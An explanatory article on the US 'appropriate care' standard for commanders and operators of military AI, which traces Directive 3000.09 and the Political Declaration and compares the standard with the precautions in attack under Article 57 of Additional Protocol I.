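# Commanders' duty to exercise appropriate care when using military AI

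## What is the duty to exercise appropriate care, and is it law?

The duty to exercise appropriate care is a standard of conduct for people who develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence (AI) in armed forces. The United States Department of Defense adopted it in 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. In 2023 the US government used the same phrase in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement of good practice that several dozen states have endorsed. The standard places the greatest demands on commanders, who have the authority to plan, decide on or authorise an attack, when they consider deploying a weapon that finds its own targets or striking a target proposed by software. It also applies to operators, who run such systems or act on their output.

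Neither text defines "appropriate care", and the phrase has no settled meaning in the law of war. Lawyers have had to work out what it means from the wording, the drafters' writings about it, and the rules that already bind commanders. It is a policy standard, not a rule of law, although much of what it covers is already law.

### The rules of war in outline

International humanitarian law (IHL), which soldiers often call the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. It binds both states and organised armed groups. Some of it is treaty law, which consists of the Hague Regulations of 1907, the four Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols, and each treaty binds the states that have joined it. The rest is customary law, which develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, and which binds all states.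 Customary law matters particularly to American commanders because the United States never joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on attacks, but accepts many of those rules as custom. West (2024) explains in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that fewer treaty rules apply to a war between a government and rebels than to a war between states, though the general principles apply to both.

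Under the principle of distinction, a party may direct its attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. It may not launch an attack without aiming it at a particular military objective. A lawful attack on a military target may still kill civilians, but under the principle of proportionality, a commander may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

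Under the rules on precautions in attack, those who plan or decide on an attack must first do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimize civilian harm. These rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. "Constant care" resembles "appropriate care", but it is a treaty obligation.

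All of these duties fall on people. West writes that a commander who relies on an AI system, rather than the system itself, is responsible for complying with the principle of distinction.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, set this definition beside the directive's other categories in a 2024 primer that Danzin reproduces in *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*. With a human-supervised autonomous weapon, an operator can watch the engagement and halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes certain "fire and forget" guided missiles, because a person picks the target. All these definitions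 depend on the part the human plays and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is, so a crude air-defence gun in automatic mode may be autonomous while a much more advanced missile is not.

West uses a narrower definition from a working paper by the United States and Canada. It covers only lethal force, and its key element is that the operator identifies no specific target before switching the weapon on. This makes care difficult because a commander who approves such a weapon approves its use in some area for some time, without knowing which vehicle or building it will hit.

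A decision support system is software that presents information or options to a person who then decides, such as a list of possible targets or an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. Many states have used computer programs for such estimates for years, but newer software does much more. Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly helped US forces orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A human still makes the decision with such a system. The worry is that they will decide badly, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can turn the decision into a formality.

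Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, and its 2023 version expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so a program that only recommends targets seems to fall outside its care clause. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, proposes to close this gap by treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The Political Declaration does not have this gap because it covers "military AI capabilities", a term broad enough to include weapons, decision support at every level, and even payroll software.

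### The wording from 2012 to 2026

The phrase "appropriate care" entered American policy on autonomous weapons with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter signed as deputy secretary of defense. The directive requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A later clause says that people who authorise the use of these weapons, direct their use or operate them "must do so with appropriate care". They must also obey the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules, and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set out when and how a force may fire.

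The same words also appear in three practical requirements. Before the department fielded a weapon outside certain pre-cleared categories, three senior officials had to ensure that its controls, doctrine and training had demonstrably enabled people to use it with appropriate care. The heads of the armed services had to certify that operators had been trained to do so. The combatant commanders, who run US operations in a given region or function, had to employ the weapons with appropriate care. Care during an attack therefore depends on earlier work by other people, since a commander can hardly be careful with a weapon whose display doesn't show what it is doing.

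When the Department of Defense reissued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) in January 2023, it replaced "must" with "will", so that the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons "will do so with appropriate care". The change almost certainly did not soften the duty. The department made similar changes elsewhere in the policy section, where weapons that "shall be designed" to allow human judgment in 2012 "will be designed" to allow it in 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article published on an official Pentagon site on the day of the reissue, states that the new text "maintains the requirement" of appropriate care. Even Human Rights Watch (2023), which thinks the policy inadequate, found that the reissue had not radically changed it.

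The drafters added a sentence to the care clause requiring any use of AI in these weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020. Under one of those principles, personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they build and use. The principles apply to AI capabilities in general, so they cover the decision support software that the directive leaves out. NATO's 2021 principles on AI in defence contain almost the same wording, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site.

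Three weeks after the reissue, on 16 February 2023, the United States unveiled the Political Declaration at a summit on military AI in The Hague. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, a trade-press report in Inside Unmanned Systems, reproduces the February text, under which personnel were to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". By 1 November, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration, it no longer contained the phrase "including appropriate levels of human judgment" or a clause on keeping humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons.

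The drafters' reasons for cutting the reference to judgment can only be inferred. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" was the American position in a long dispute with states and campaigners who wanted "meaningful human control", and a text meant to attract many governments' signatures was better off without either phrase. West finds the omission unsurprising for that reason. The idea of judgment nevertheless remained in the Declaration. The February version of the measure on training already mentioned "context-informed judgments", and by November the drafters had added "appropriate" before that phrase.

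The American wording may have to change again. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Secretary of War (his administration's title for the defense secretary) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, which fell in early September 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

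### Measure E and the measures beside it

The standard is measure E of the ten in the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Under it, states should make sure that "relevant personnel exercise appropriate care" when they develop, deploy or use military AI, which includes weapons that incorporate it.

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, is the fullest explanation from anyone close to the drafting. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, though Chris Jenks, a law professor who advises the US Army's senior lawyer on the law of war, did not. They explain that the word "relevant" was included because different people build, deploy and use a system, and not everyone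 in a defence ministry does any of these things. They add that the Declaration's measure on oversight by senior officials covers only development and deployment. Use falls under measure B, on compliance with international law, and under measures E and G. Within the Declaration, appropriate care therefore matters most when a commander is about to use a system.

Under Measure F, states should make the development of military AI, including its methods, data, design process and written records, "transparent to and auditable by" the defence staff concerned. Under Measure G, people who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limitations, make judgments that fit the context, and resist automation bias.

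The three measures depend on one another. Suppose a commander needs to know whether the data used to develop a program for recognising military trucks included the farm vehicles common in the area. The answer exists only if the developers documented their data, as measure F provides, and the commander will think to ask only after the kind of training that measure G describes. Waiting for the answer before approving a strike is then a matter of care under measure E. Steene and Jenks call measures E and G "mutually reinforcing" and advise reading the whole Declaration together. They also say that measure F provides transparency only to a state's own defence personnel. Victims, journalists and other governments therefore cannot use it to see the records and find out how much care a commander took.

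### What the phrase means

Steene and Jenks say little about what appropriate care consists of. They write that when armed forces use AI in an armed conflict, appropriate care "would of course include adherence to the law of armed conflict". For the people who develop and buy systems, they cite a 2022 Pentagon strategy, in which care means considering the risks of an AI project from the start and reducing them, while still allowing development at the pace the defence strategy needs. For commanders, the commentary therefore sets compliance with the law of armed conflict as a minimum. The word "include" implies that care requires something more, but the commentary does not specify what.

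The directive supports the same conclusion, but it relates care to law differently. Its care clause joins "with appropriate care" and "in accordance with the law of war" with "and", as if care were a requirement in addition to legality, whereas the commentary treats legality as part of care. Either way, a commander who breaks the law has failed to take appropriate care, and it is possible to fail in this duty without breaking the law.

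American officials have described care and human judgment each as part of the other. The February draft of the Declaration made judgment a part of care. In the primer that Danzin reprints, the Congressional Research Service instead makes care a part of judgment, which covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, including a determination that it will be used with appropriate care. Because the two ideas overlap so heavily, arguments over judgment are also arguments over care.

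West, a Canadian scholar of national security law who served ten years as an army officer, builds her definition from those arguments. She wrote to support Canada, which with Portugal leads the endorsing states' working group on measures E, F and G. She starts from "meaningful human control", a term that emerged in 2014 from meetings under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states discuss autonomous weapons. States have never agreed on what such control requires, but West finds elements that recur across the proposals. In these, the human operator makes a conscious decision based on enough accurate information about how the weapon works and the setting in which it will operate. The operator is also thoroughly trained, and the weapon behaves predictably. Many humanitarian and campaigning organisations also want a human to take some positive action to authorise a direct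 attack.

The United States has refused to adopt the term and has called the effort to define it "misplaced". It gave its reasons in a 2018 working paper, which West summarises. On the American view, a machine should carry out the intentions of its commander and operator, and the serious risk is that it does something nobody intended. The degree of human control is a poor guide to whether that will happen. A soldier has complete control over a rifle and can still shoot the wrong person. Conversely, a ship's captain who switches on an automatic defence against a salvo of missiles gives up control over each shot, but may have judged the situation well. The United States therefore prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a broader notion and includes the decision to use the weapon at all.

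The preference still carries obligations. West draws on the political scientist Heather Roff, who derives two from the requirement of human judgment. The people who deploy a weapon must understand how it will operate in realistic surroundings, and the weapon must be tested enough to give them evidence of its reliability. The two camps now want many of the same things: a user who knows the system and the setting, is trained and decides deliberately, and a weapon that behaves as expected. West observes that measures E to G contain these shared elements. The Declaration does not specify where "in the loop" a human must be, that is, at which point between activation and impact a person has to act.

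She concludes from this that appropriate care means commanders and operators make "conscious, context-specific decisions" about an AI system. These decisions should take into account the system's function, their own training on it, their knowledge of the target and its environment, and the requirements of IHL. An operator who approves every suggested target by reflex has not made a conscious decision, and a commander who clears a weapon for general use because it performed well on a desert range has not made a decision specific to the town where it will operate.

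West describes the background to this reading as "not definitive", and one inference in it is weak. Diplomats who leave out two disputed terms have not necessarily agreed on what the terms have in common. They may have settled on "appropriate care" because each government could interpret it in its own way. Most of the definition does not depend on this history, however, because understanding of the system, training and judgment in context are all in the text of measure G, and compliance with IHL is in measure B. The derivation also requires only one side to give something up. Many supporters of meaningful human control mainly wanted a human involved in each attack, and West's definition drops that requirement.

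The dispute continues, and its vocabulary is shifting. The Cove reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. It also quotes British defence documents that combine the rival terms: the United Kingdom operates under "appropriate human oversight", and elsewhere explains its position as meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

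### Legal status

Within the US military, appropriate care is binding policy. Directive 3000.09 applies throughout the Department of Defense, including the armed services and the combatant commands. But the department made the policy and can remake it on the signature of a deputy secretary, which is how it issued both versions. The 2012 text also contains a telling exception. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive the checks that senior officials otherwise had to carry out before a new kind of autonomous weapon entered service, and one of these was the check that people were able to use it with appropriate care. The legal review of the weapon was the one check that the deputy secretary could not waive. (The waiver did not release commanders in the field from the care clause.)

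The Political Declaration is a political commitment by the states that have endorsed it, of which West counted 54 in September 2024. The drafters used "should" for the ten measures and "will" only for a closing list of undertakings, which says that endorsing states will implement the measures, make their commitment public and release appropriate information about what they have done. A government that ignores this breaks its word and may lose some standing with its allies, but that alone does not violate international law. Steene and Jenks state that the Declaration does not change its endorsers' existing legal obligations or add new ones.

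Existing obligations still apply, however, and some failures of care violate them. An American commander who has no training on an autonomous weapon but approves its use against warships far out at sea, with no civilians nearby, has disregarded policy but probably broken no rule of IHL. A commander who sends a weapon down a market street knowing that it cannot tell fighters from shoppers has violated IHL, and this would be true for any state's commander, even without the directive or the Declaration. In West's view the overlap is large, because appropriate care "mirrors" what IHL and the doctrines of command already expect of a commander. If she is right, the standard adds little to what the law demands of an attack and mainly spells out what those demands involve when the weapon or the adviser is a machine.

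The boundary between policy and law could also move. The Declaration was meant to begin a process towards strong international norms. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a US Senate committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgment in the military's use of AI.

### Is "appropriate" too vague?

One weakness of a standard of appropriate care is that hardly anyone believes their own care is inappropriate. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, criticized the directive's other vague phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment." It noted that the Pentagon kept this requirement in 2023 and again did not clarify it. The same criticism applies to the care clause. The Senate's bill would repeat the omission. It would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless appropriate human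 judgment plays a part, but NOTUS found nothing in its text on what that judgment would look like.

Vague rules have sometimes held back autonomous weapons. Some Pentagon leaders read the 2012 directive so conservatively that it became a bureaucratic barrier to developing any autonomous systems, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. They misread the directive, which neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS before the directive was reissued in 2023, pointed out that the phrase never occurs in the department's policy. It is not in the policy section of the 2023 version either. Yet in June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The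 statement is defensible if the loop includes the decision to activate the weapon, but it is an odd description of a policy whose central definition is of a weapon that needs no human after activation. It suggests that the confusion reaches people whose job is to explain the rules. The confusion also extends beyond the standard of care. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the problem that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

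The American reply, from 2018, is about judgment, but it also applies to care. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible because there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ with the weapon, the domain and type of warfare, and the operational setting, and can even differ between functions of a single weapon. For example, under the directive's 2023 text, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A supervised system that defends a base or ship against a sudden mass of incoming missiles does not need this approval if it selects only objects, not people, as targets. Time is short in such an attack, the targets are missiles, and requiring a person to approve each shot could get the crew killed. The same requirement might be reasonable for a weapon that hunts vehicles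 on a road full of refugees.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants one fixed level of human involvement for all weapons. It is a weaker answer to critics who ask what a commander must weigh in a particular case, and how anyone could tell afterwards that the care fell short. IHL also contains open-ended words, such as "excessive" and "feasible", but states argued at length over "everything feasible" before they adopted it, and lawyers have since had decades of commentary and practice to narrow it down. "Appropriate care" has a few lines of commentary by Steene and Jenks and a think-tank paper by West. West's definition is the more useful of the two to an investigator because, although it does not fix how much care is enough, it identifies facts to look for: what the commander knew about the system, what training they had on it, and what they knew about the target and the people around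 it.

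## Which existing rules on precautions in attack does it match?

West's claim that appropriate care mirrors existing law is easiest to test against Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which a diplomatic conference negotiated between 1974 and 1977. Before the Protocol, lawyers had to derive a commander's duty to take precautions from custom and a broad reading of older treaties, as Quéguiner (2006) explains in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. Quéguiner was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop IHL.

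The table sets each duty in the article beside the part of appropriate care, mostly as West defines it, that it matches.

| Article 57 | Who must act | Demand when AI is involved | Matching part of appropriate care |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Constant care | Everyone involved in military operations | Watch how any system, armed or not, endangers civilians | Attention throughout deployment and use |
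| (2)(a)(i) Verify the target | Those who plan or decide | Test the system's output against other information | Knowledge of the target; resistance to automation bias |
| (2)(a)(ii) Choose means and methods | Those who plan or decide | Compare the AI system with the other feasible options | Knowledge of the system's function and of the surroundings |
| (2)(a)(iii) Refrain from disproportionate attacks | Those who plan or decide | Weigh harm against advantage, with the software's estimate only as evidence | Conscious decision in context |
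| (2)(b) Cancel or suspend | Anyone in a position to act | Notice when the facts change, and stop the attack if the system allows it | Operator's training; continuing attention |
| (2)(c) Warn civilians | The attacking side | Know roughly when and where the system will strike | Knowledge of how the system will behave |
| (3) Choose the less harmful target | Whoever selects the target | Compare the danger to civilians across the proposed targets | Conscious decision in context |

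### Who must take the precautions

Article 57(1) provides that "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population" in military operations, but it does not specify who owes this duty. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 restatement of the law on cyber operations, interprets it as binding everyone involved at every stage. Jensen (2020), one of the experts who wrote the manual, applies the duty to unarmed autonomous systems in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. He draws on a 2018 argument by Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja that a driverless military vehicle should avoid injuring civilians, and that a drone that loses contact with its operator should not crash into civilian property. Jenks later co-wrote the commentary on the Political Declaration.

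The duties in Article 57(2)(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference, Switzerland objected that these words could burden junior officers with a responsibility that belonged to the high command, and several other delegations, including Austria and Sweden, made similar statements. A large majority wanted a single provision that would also cover close combat, where a low-ranking officer may have to decide the fate of nearby civilians. The ICRC's 1987 commentary concludes that the high command must instruct its personnel well enough for even junior members to act correctly, which is the closest Article 57 comes to a duty to train people.

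In a modern air strike, the person who releases the weapon may decide very little. Jensen retells an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot flies to a target already approved by a planning cell that includes a lawyer. Bad weather hides the target, and the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer to time the release, and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot never gathers intelligence or makes a legal analysis, so the duties to verify the target and weigh civilian harm rest mainly on the planners and the commander. An operator who approves targets proposed by software may be in much the same position as the pilot. The difference is that a program, which has no legal duties, has done some of the planners' work. Whoever plans or decides on the strike has to treat the program's output as information to assess.

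Jensen reads the phrase even more broadly, to include the people who research, produce, review and approve autonomous weapons. He needs this reading to answer the objection that such weapons leave nobody accountable. The wording hardly supports it, since an engineer who trains a program to recognise vehicles three years before a war has not planned or decided on any attack. The wording much better fits the commander who sends the weapon into battle.

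Jensen and the ICRC disagree about whether Article 57 requires human judgment at all. The ICRC, as quoted by Jensen, holds that the rules on attacks require "context-specific judgements" from the people who plan, decide on and carry them out. West describes appropriate care in almost the same words. Jensen answers that the article prescribes an analysis without specifying who or what must perform it, and that machines may one day perform it as well as people or better. He correctly points out that states have never agreed that the law requires a human to select each target. But his argument would not relieve commanders of any duty, because he also holds that the person who orders an autonomous weapon into battle must comply with Article 57. Measure E of the Political Declaration is narrower than the law as Jensen sees it, because it places the duty of care on "relevant personnel", which excludes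 machines.

### What the duties require before an attack

Quéguiner writes that the duty to do "everything feasible to verify" a target does not require a correct result, but that anyone in doubt must seek more information. An attack on mere suspicion, he writes, violates the principle of distinction. He criticizes American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, which reportedly relied on intercepts of satellite phones. Tracing a phone shows where the phone is, but its owner may have given it to someone else. Even a sophisticated program that infers a person's identity from phone records has the same weakness.

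The 2017 report of an International Law Association study group, *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare*, lists circumstances that call for more checking, two of which apply particularly well to AI. Confusion with civilians is more likely when identification rests mainly on "patterns of life" (habits and movements observed over time), the kind of data that targeting software processes in bulk. Past errors by similar sources or about similar targets also matter. For example, a commander who knows that a program mistook farm trucks for rocket launchers last month has reason to check more carefully when it identifies launchers again.

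The duty to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm covers more than accurate aim. Quéguiner gives examples involving the timing, place and angle of an attack. Allied bombers in the Second World War struck factories in occupied countries at hours when the workers were away. In 1991 the coalition gave up an amphibious assault on Kuwait City partly because it would have led to fighting among civilians. Pilots in the same war were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb released too early or too late would probably fall in the river.

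It is more controversial whether the duty also governs the choice of weapon. Danielle Infeld argued in 1992 that the law never requires an attacker to use the most discriminating weapon, provided that the civilian harm is proportionate. Quéguiner thinks this is too narrow because it would leave the clause on means and methods with almost no effect. In his view, a state need not buy precise weapons but must use those it has whenever practically possible. The study group similarly finds no general obligation to use the most precise technology in every attack, but it concludes that an attacker must use a particular weapon when doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. The group expressly extends this reasoning to increasingly autonomous weapons. The reasoning supports using AI in some attacks and rules it out in others, depending on which available option would spare more civilians.

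Planners and commanders must also refrain from disproportionate attacks, and they may weigh only a "concrete and direct" military advantage against civilian harm. According to the study group, a concrete advantage is tangible and a direct one follows closely from the attack, so hoped-for long-term gains do not count. The value of what the attack may destroy depends on circumstances. In the group's example, an abandoned shepherd's shed has little value until civilians take shelter in it. Software using last week's images will still count the shed as empty, and only someone with newer information will know that its estimate is wrong.

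When an attacker could gain a similar military advantage from any of several targets, Article 57(3) requires choosing the one that endangers civilians least. Quéguiner gives the example of a choice between a telephone exchange in a town and the transmission lines far outside it. A program that ranks targets by military value alone does not compare the danger to civilians, and neither does an officer who works down its list from the top. Even Jensen accepts that this decision "inherently requires judgment", and he therefore concludes that an autonomous weapon would have to be able to make it correctly.

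Finally, the attacker must give "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit", for example because surprise is essential. A warning must come early enough for people to escape, but not so early that they stop believing it. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 that it might strike the state broadcaster in Belgrade and struck it eleven days later, by which time, Quéguiner writes, the threat no longer seemed plausible. A commander who lets an autonomous weapon choose the time and place of a strike will find it harder to give a useful warning. Civilians who stay after a warning are still civilians. In 2006 the Israeli justice minister reportedly said that anyone still in southern Lebanon could be considered a supporter of Hezbollah, a position that Quéguiner calls "legally untenable". Software that treated staying as evidence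 of being a fighter would make the same error about every household that remained.

### Stopping an attack

An attack must be cancelled or suspended if the target turns out not to be military or the expected harm turns out to be excessive, but the rule does not specify who must do this. Quéguiner concludes that it binds everyone at every level who learns something the planners did not know. His examples from the 1999 war over Kosovo include a pilot who, after launching an attack on a radar station, noticed a church beside it and steered the weapon into a wood.

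A tank driver ordered to fire on a bridge who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it must at least suspend fire until they have left or headquarters confirms the order. Some commentators would exempt the lowest-ranking soldiers from judging proportionality, because only the planners can see what destroying all the bridges would achieve. Quéguiner agrees that the military advantage should be judged for the operation as a whole, but the driver can't assume that the planners allowed for the civilians. An operator watching the video feed from an autonomous weapon may likewise be the only person who knows that a crowd has arrived, but can use that knowledge only if the weapon can still be called off.

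### What "feasible" means

Article 57 does not define "feasible" because the delegates could not agree on a definition. According to the ICRC (2021), the only guidance in the negotiating record is that judging feasibility means balancing humanitarian considerations against those relevant to military success.

The disagreement was about how much weight to give military success. When states signed the Protocol, the British delegation understood "feasible" to cover whatever was practically feasible in all the circumstances, "including those relevant to the success of military operations". According to Quéguiner, the ICRC objected in its 1987 commentary that this seemed to allow armed forces to put their military interests ahead of humanitarian ones. By the time the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it had changed its declaration to define a feasible precaution as one that is practicable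 or practically possible in all the circumstances ruling at the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations". The same formula appears in two protocols to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the study group found it widely accepted.

Quéguiner takes a position between these. He writes that armed forces need not do what is objectively impossible, but cannot be content with "merely doing what is possible" either. The second half is loosely worded, since nobody can do more than is possible. He seems to mean that a force has to make a real effort and not just do what is convenient. In practice he relies on a distinction between negligence and honest error. If an attacker takes every feasible precaution in good faith and still hits the wrong building, the state is not responsible under international law, but it is responsible if the mistake came from negligence.

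For AI, this distinction depends on what people knew about the system's errors. If a commander knows from tests that a program mislabels one vehicle in ten, and it mislabels one in an attack, the commander can hardly call the result an honest mistake unless somebody took the feasible steps to catch the error. However, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia observed that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily show that they are inadequate. Quéguiner accepts this but adds that investigators must still examine the particular incident, and that an armed force whose precautions have failed must adjust them.

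The British military manual's list of relevant circumstances includes the urgency of the situation, the intelligence on the target, the weapons available, the weather, the proximity of civilians and the risk to the commander's own troops. The American manual of 2015 adds the time, resources or money a precaution would take. The study group rejected money as a factor because it is a remote consideration that a force could use to manipulate the duty, but accepted that a commander may save a scarce weapon for an attack where it would be more useful. It also accepted that commanders may consider the protection of their own soldiers, but said this does not automatically outweigh the protection of civilians.

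According to the study group, a commander may dispense with a precaution as infeasible only in exceptional cases, and the attacker has to justify the exception. If a force lacks the means to establish that a target is military, it must look for other ways to find out, and if there are none, it must not attack.

Much of the time pressure around military AI is self-inflicted. A crew under missile attack has only seconds to act, but a headquarters creates its own shortage of time if it adopts software that can propose a hundred targets a day and then gives an officer twenty seconds to review each one. The manuals do not deal with this case, but if feasibility is an exception that must be justified, lack of time is a poor justification for someone who could have approved fewer strikes.

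### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done, a standard with two main sources. The first is a United Kingdom reservation to Additional Protocol I, under which commanders necessarily decide based on their assessment of the information from all sources that is "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". The second is the tribunal's judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the trial judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

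The test depends on what was expected at the moment of decision, so an attack does not become unlawful because it turned out badly. The study group explains that the test is also objective. Two reasonable commanders may decide differently without either breaking the law, but a commander who sincerely considers the harm acceptable still violates the rule if no reasonable commander would agree.

The words "well-informed" and "reasonable use" matter a great deal when the information comes from a machine. A commander who had a program's casualty estimate but never asked what the program counts would hardly have made reasonable use of it. Commanders also cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant. The committee on the NATO bombing held that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, and must direct the forces to use the available technical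 means to identify them properly. If test reports on an AI system exist and the commander can get them, they are presumably part of the information reasonably available. This would give the Political Declaration's measures on documentation and training some legal effect, because a court can expect a reasonable commander to know more when the state records more about its systems and teaches its officers more.

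A scholar whom the study group cites calls the standard "nebulous", and some members of the group suggested a large survey to find out what military personnel and civilians would consider proportionate in a range of scenarios. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen cites, argues that proportionality is not inherently tied to military commanders' judgment, and that the law could develop a different standard for fully autonomous weapons. No such standard exists yet, and the tribunal's formula suits AI reasonably well because it focuses on what a person knew and how they used that knowledge.

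### Is constant care a duty of its own?

"Constant care" is the phrase in Article 57 that sounds most like "appropriate care", so it matters whether a commander can violate it without also violating one of the article's more specific duties. The argument that a commander cannot starts from the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which describes the rest of the article as "the practical application of this principle". On this view, paragraph 1 is a preamble that states an aim, and the other paragraphs contain everything a commander must do. The article's title, "Precautions in attack", also supports this reading.

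Quéguiner accepts that the two paragraphs are closely connected but argues that the first still has legal force. Paragraph 2 applies to an "attack", an act of violence against the enemy, whereas paragraph 1 applies to "military operations", which include troop movements, manoeuvres and withdrawals before any fighting. If paragraph 1 only summarised the rules on attacks, the drafters would have had no reason to use the wider term. The study group agreed, and regarded constant care as a duty of conduct that requires diligence in preventing harm, with more care due as the risk to civilians rises. It also found support in the British manual, under which commanders planning any operation must bear in mind its effect on civilians and reduce it as much as possible.

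The argument from the wording is strong, and nobody in these exchanges explains what paragraph 1 would be for if it had no effect of its own. It is less clear what the duty requires in practice. Article 57(2) requires a commander to take specific steps, which include verifying targets, choosing means and methods of attack, refraining from or cancelling some attacks, and giving warnings. Constant care only requires the commander to be careful, and "appropriate care" is vague in the same way. Still, constant care covers uses of AI that the duties on attacks do not. A driverless supply convoy that speeds through a village is taking part in a military operation but attacking nobody. If the commander sent it knowing that its sensors often miss pedestrians, the commander has violated the duty of constant care in Article 57.

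### Must precautions come before proportionality?

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, warns that decision support systems may reduce the commander's judgment about proportionality to a calculation. Some armed forces had already moved in this direction before AI by setting a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. An officer under pressure may come to treat any strike below that number as lawful, and a program that proposes strikes faster than people can discuss them makes this more likely.

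Dorsey wants commanders to treat proportionality as a final safeguard. A commander should first exercise constant care and take every feasible precaution, and should weigh proportionality only when some civilian harm still appears unavoidable. Until then, the commander does not know how much harm to weigh. Dorsey accepts that new facts may call for new precautions and another assessment, but she objects to starting by asking how many civilian deaths the target is worth.

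Article 57 lists verification, the choice of means and the proportionality rule side by side, as duties on the same people, and does not set this order. The prohibition of disproportionate attacks is "absolute and not subject to feasibility" (ICRC, 2020), whereas the duty to take precautions extends only to what is feasible. A commander who sees at once that a strike on a crowded hospital district would be excessive by any available means can abandon it without first working through every precaution.

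Dorsey's argument is stronger when the attack goes ahead. Suppose that planners expect a strike on an ammunition store to kill two cleaners, which would not be excessive. If the cleaners go home at six and the store will still be there at seven, a strike at five is unlawful even though it is proportionate, because waiting was a feasible precaution. A program that reports "two expected deaths, within the limit" addresses proportionality but not whether the commander could feasibly reduce the harm. Whichever the commander considers first, the estimate of harm must assume that all feasible precautions have been taken, or the commander is weighing a different attack from the one that will take place.

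### What the United States accepts as custom

These duties bind American commanders only to the extent that they are customary law. In *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, part of the ICRC's study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) combine constant care and all feasible precautions in a single rule and find that state practice has established it as custom. The study group adds that the duty to take precautions applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

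American officials have accepted much of this. In 2009 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, called the clause on means and methods an "accurate statement" of a fundamental principle of the law of war. In a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes, Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, referred to "the obligation to take feasible precautions for the protection of the civilian population". Since a December 2016 amendment reversed its earlier text, the American manual has also required commanders to count civilians whom the enemy uses as human shields when they judge whether an attack would be excessive. None of these statements deals with constant care as a separate duty or with the choice between similar targets, so they do not show that the United States accepts either rule as Article 57 states it.

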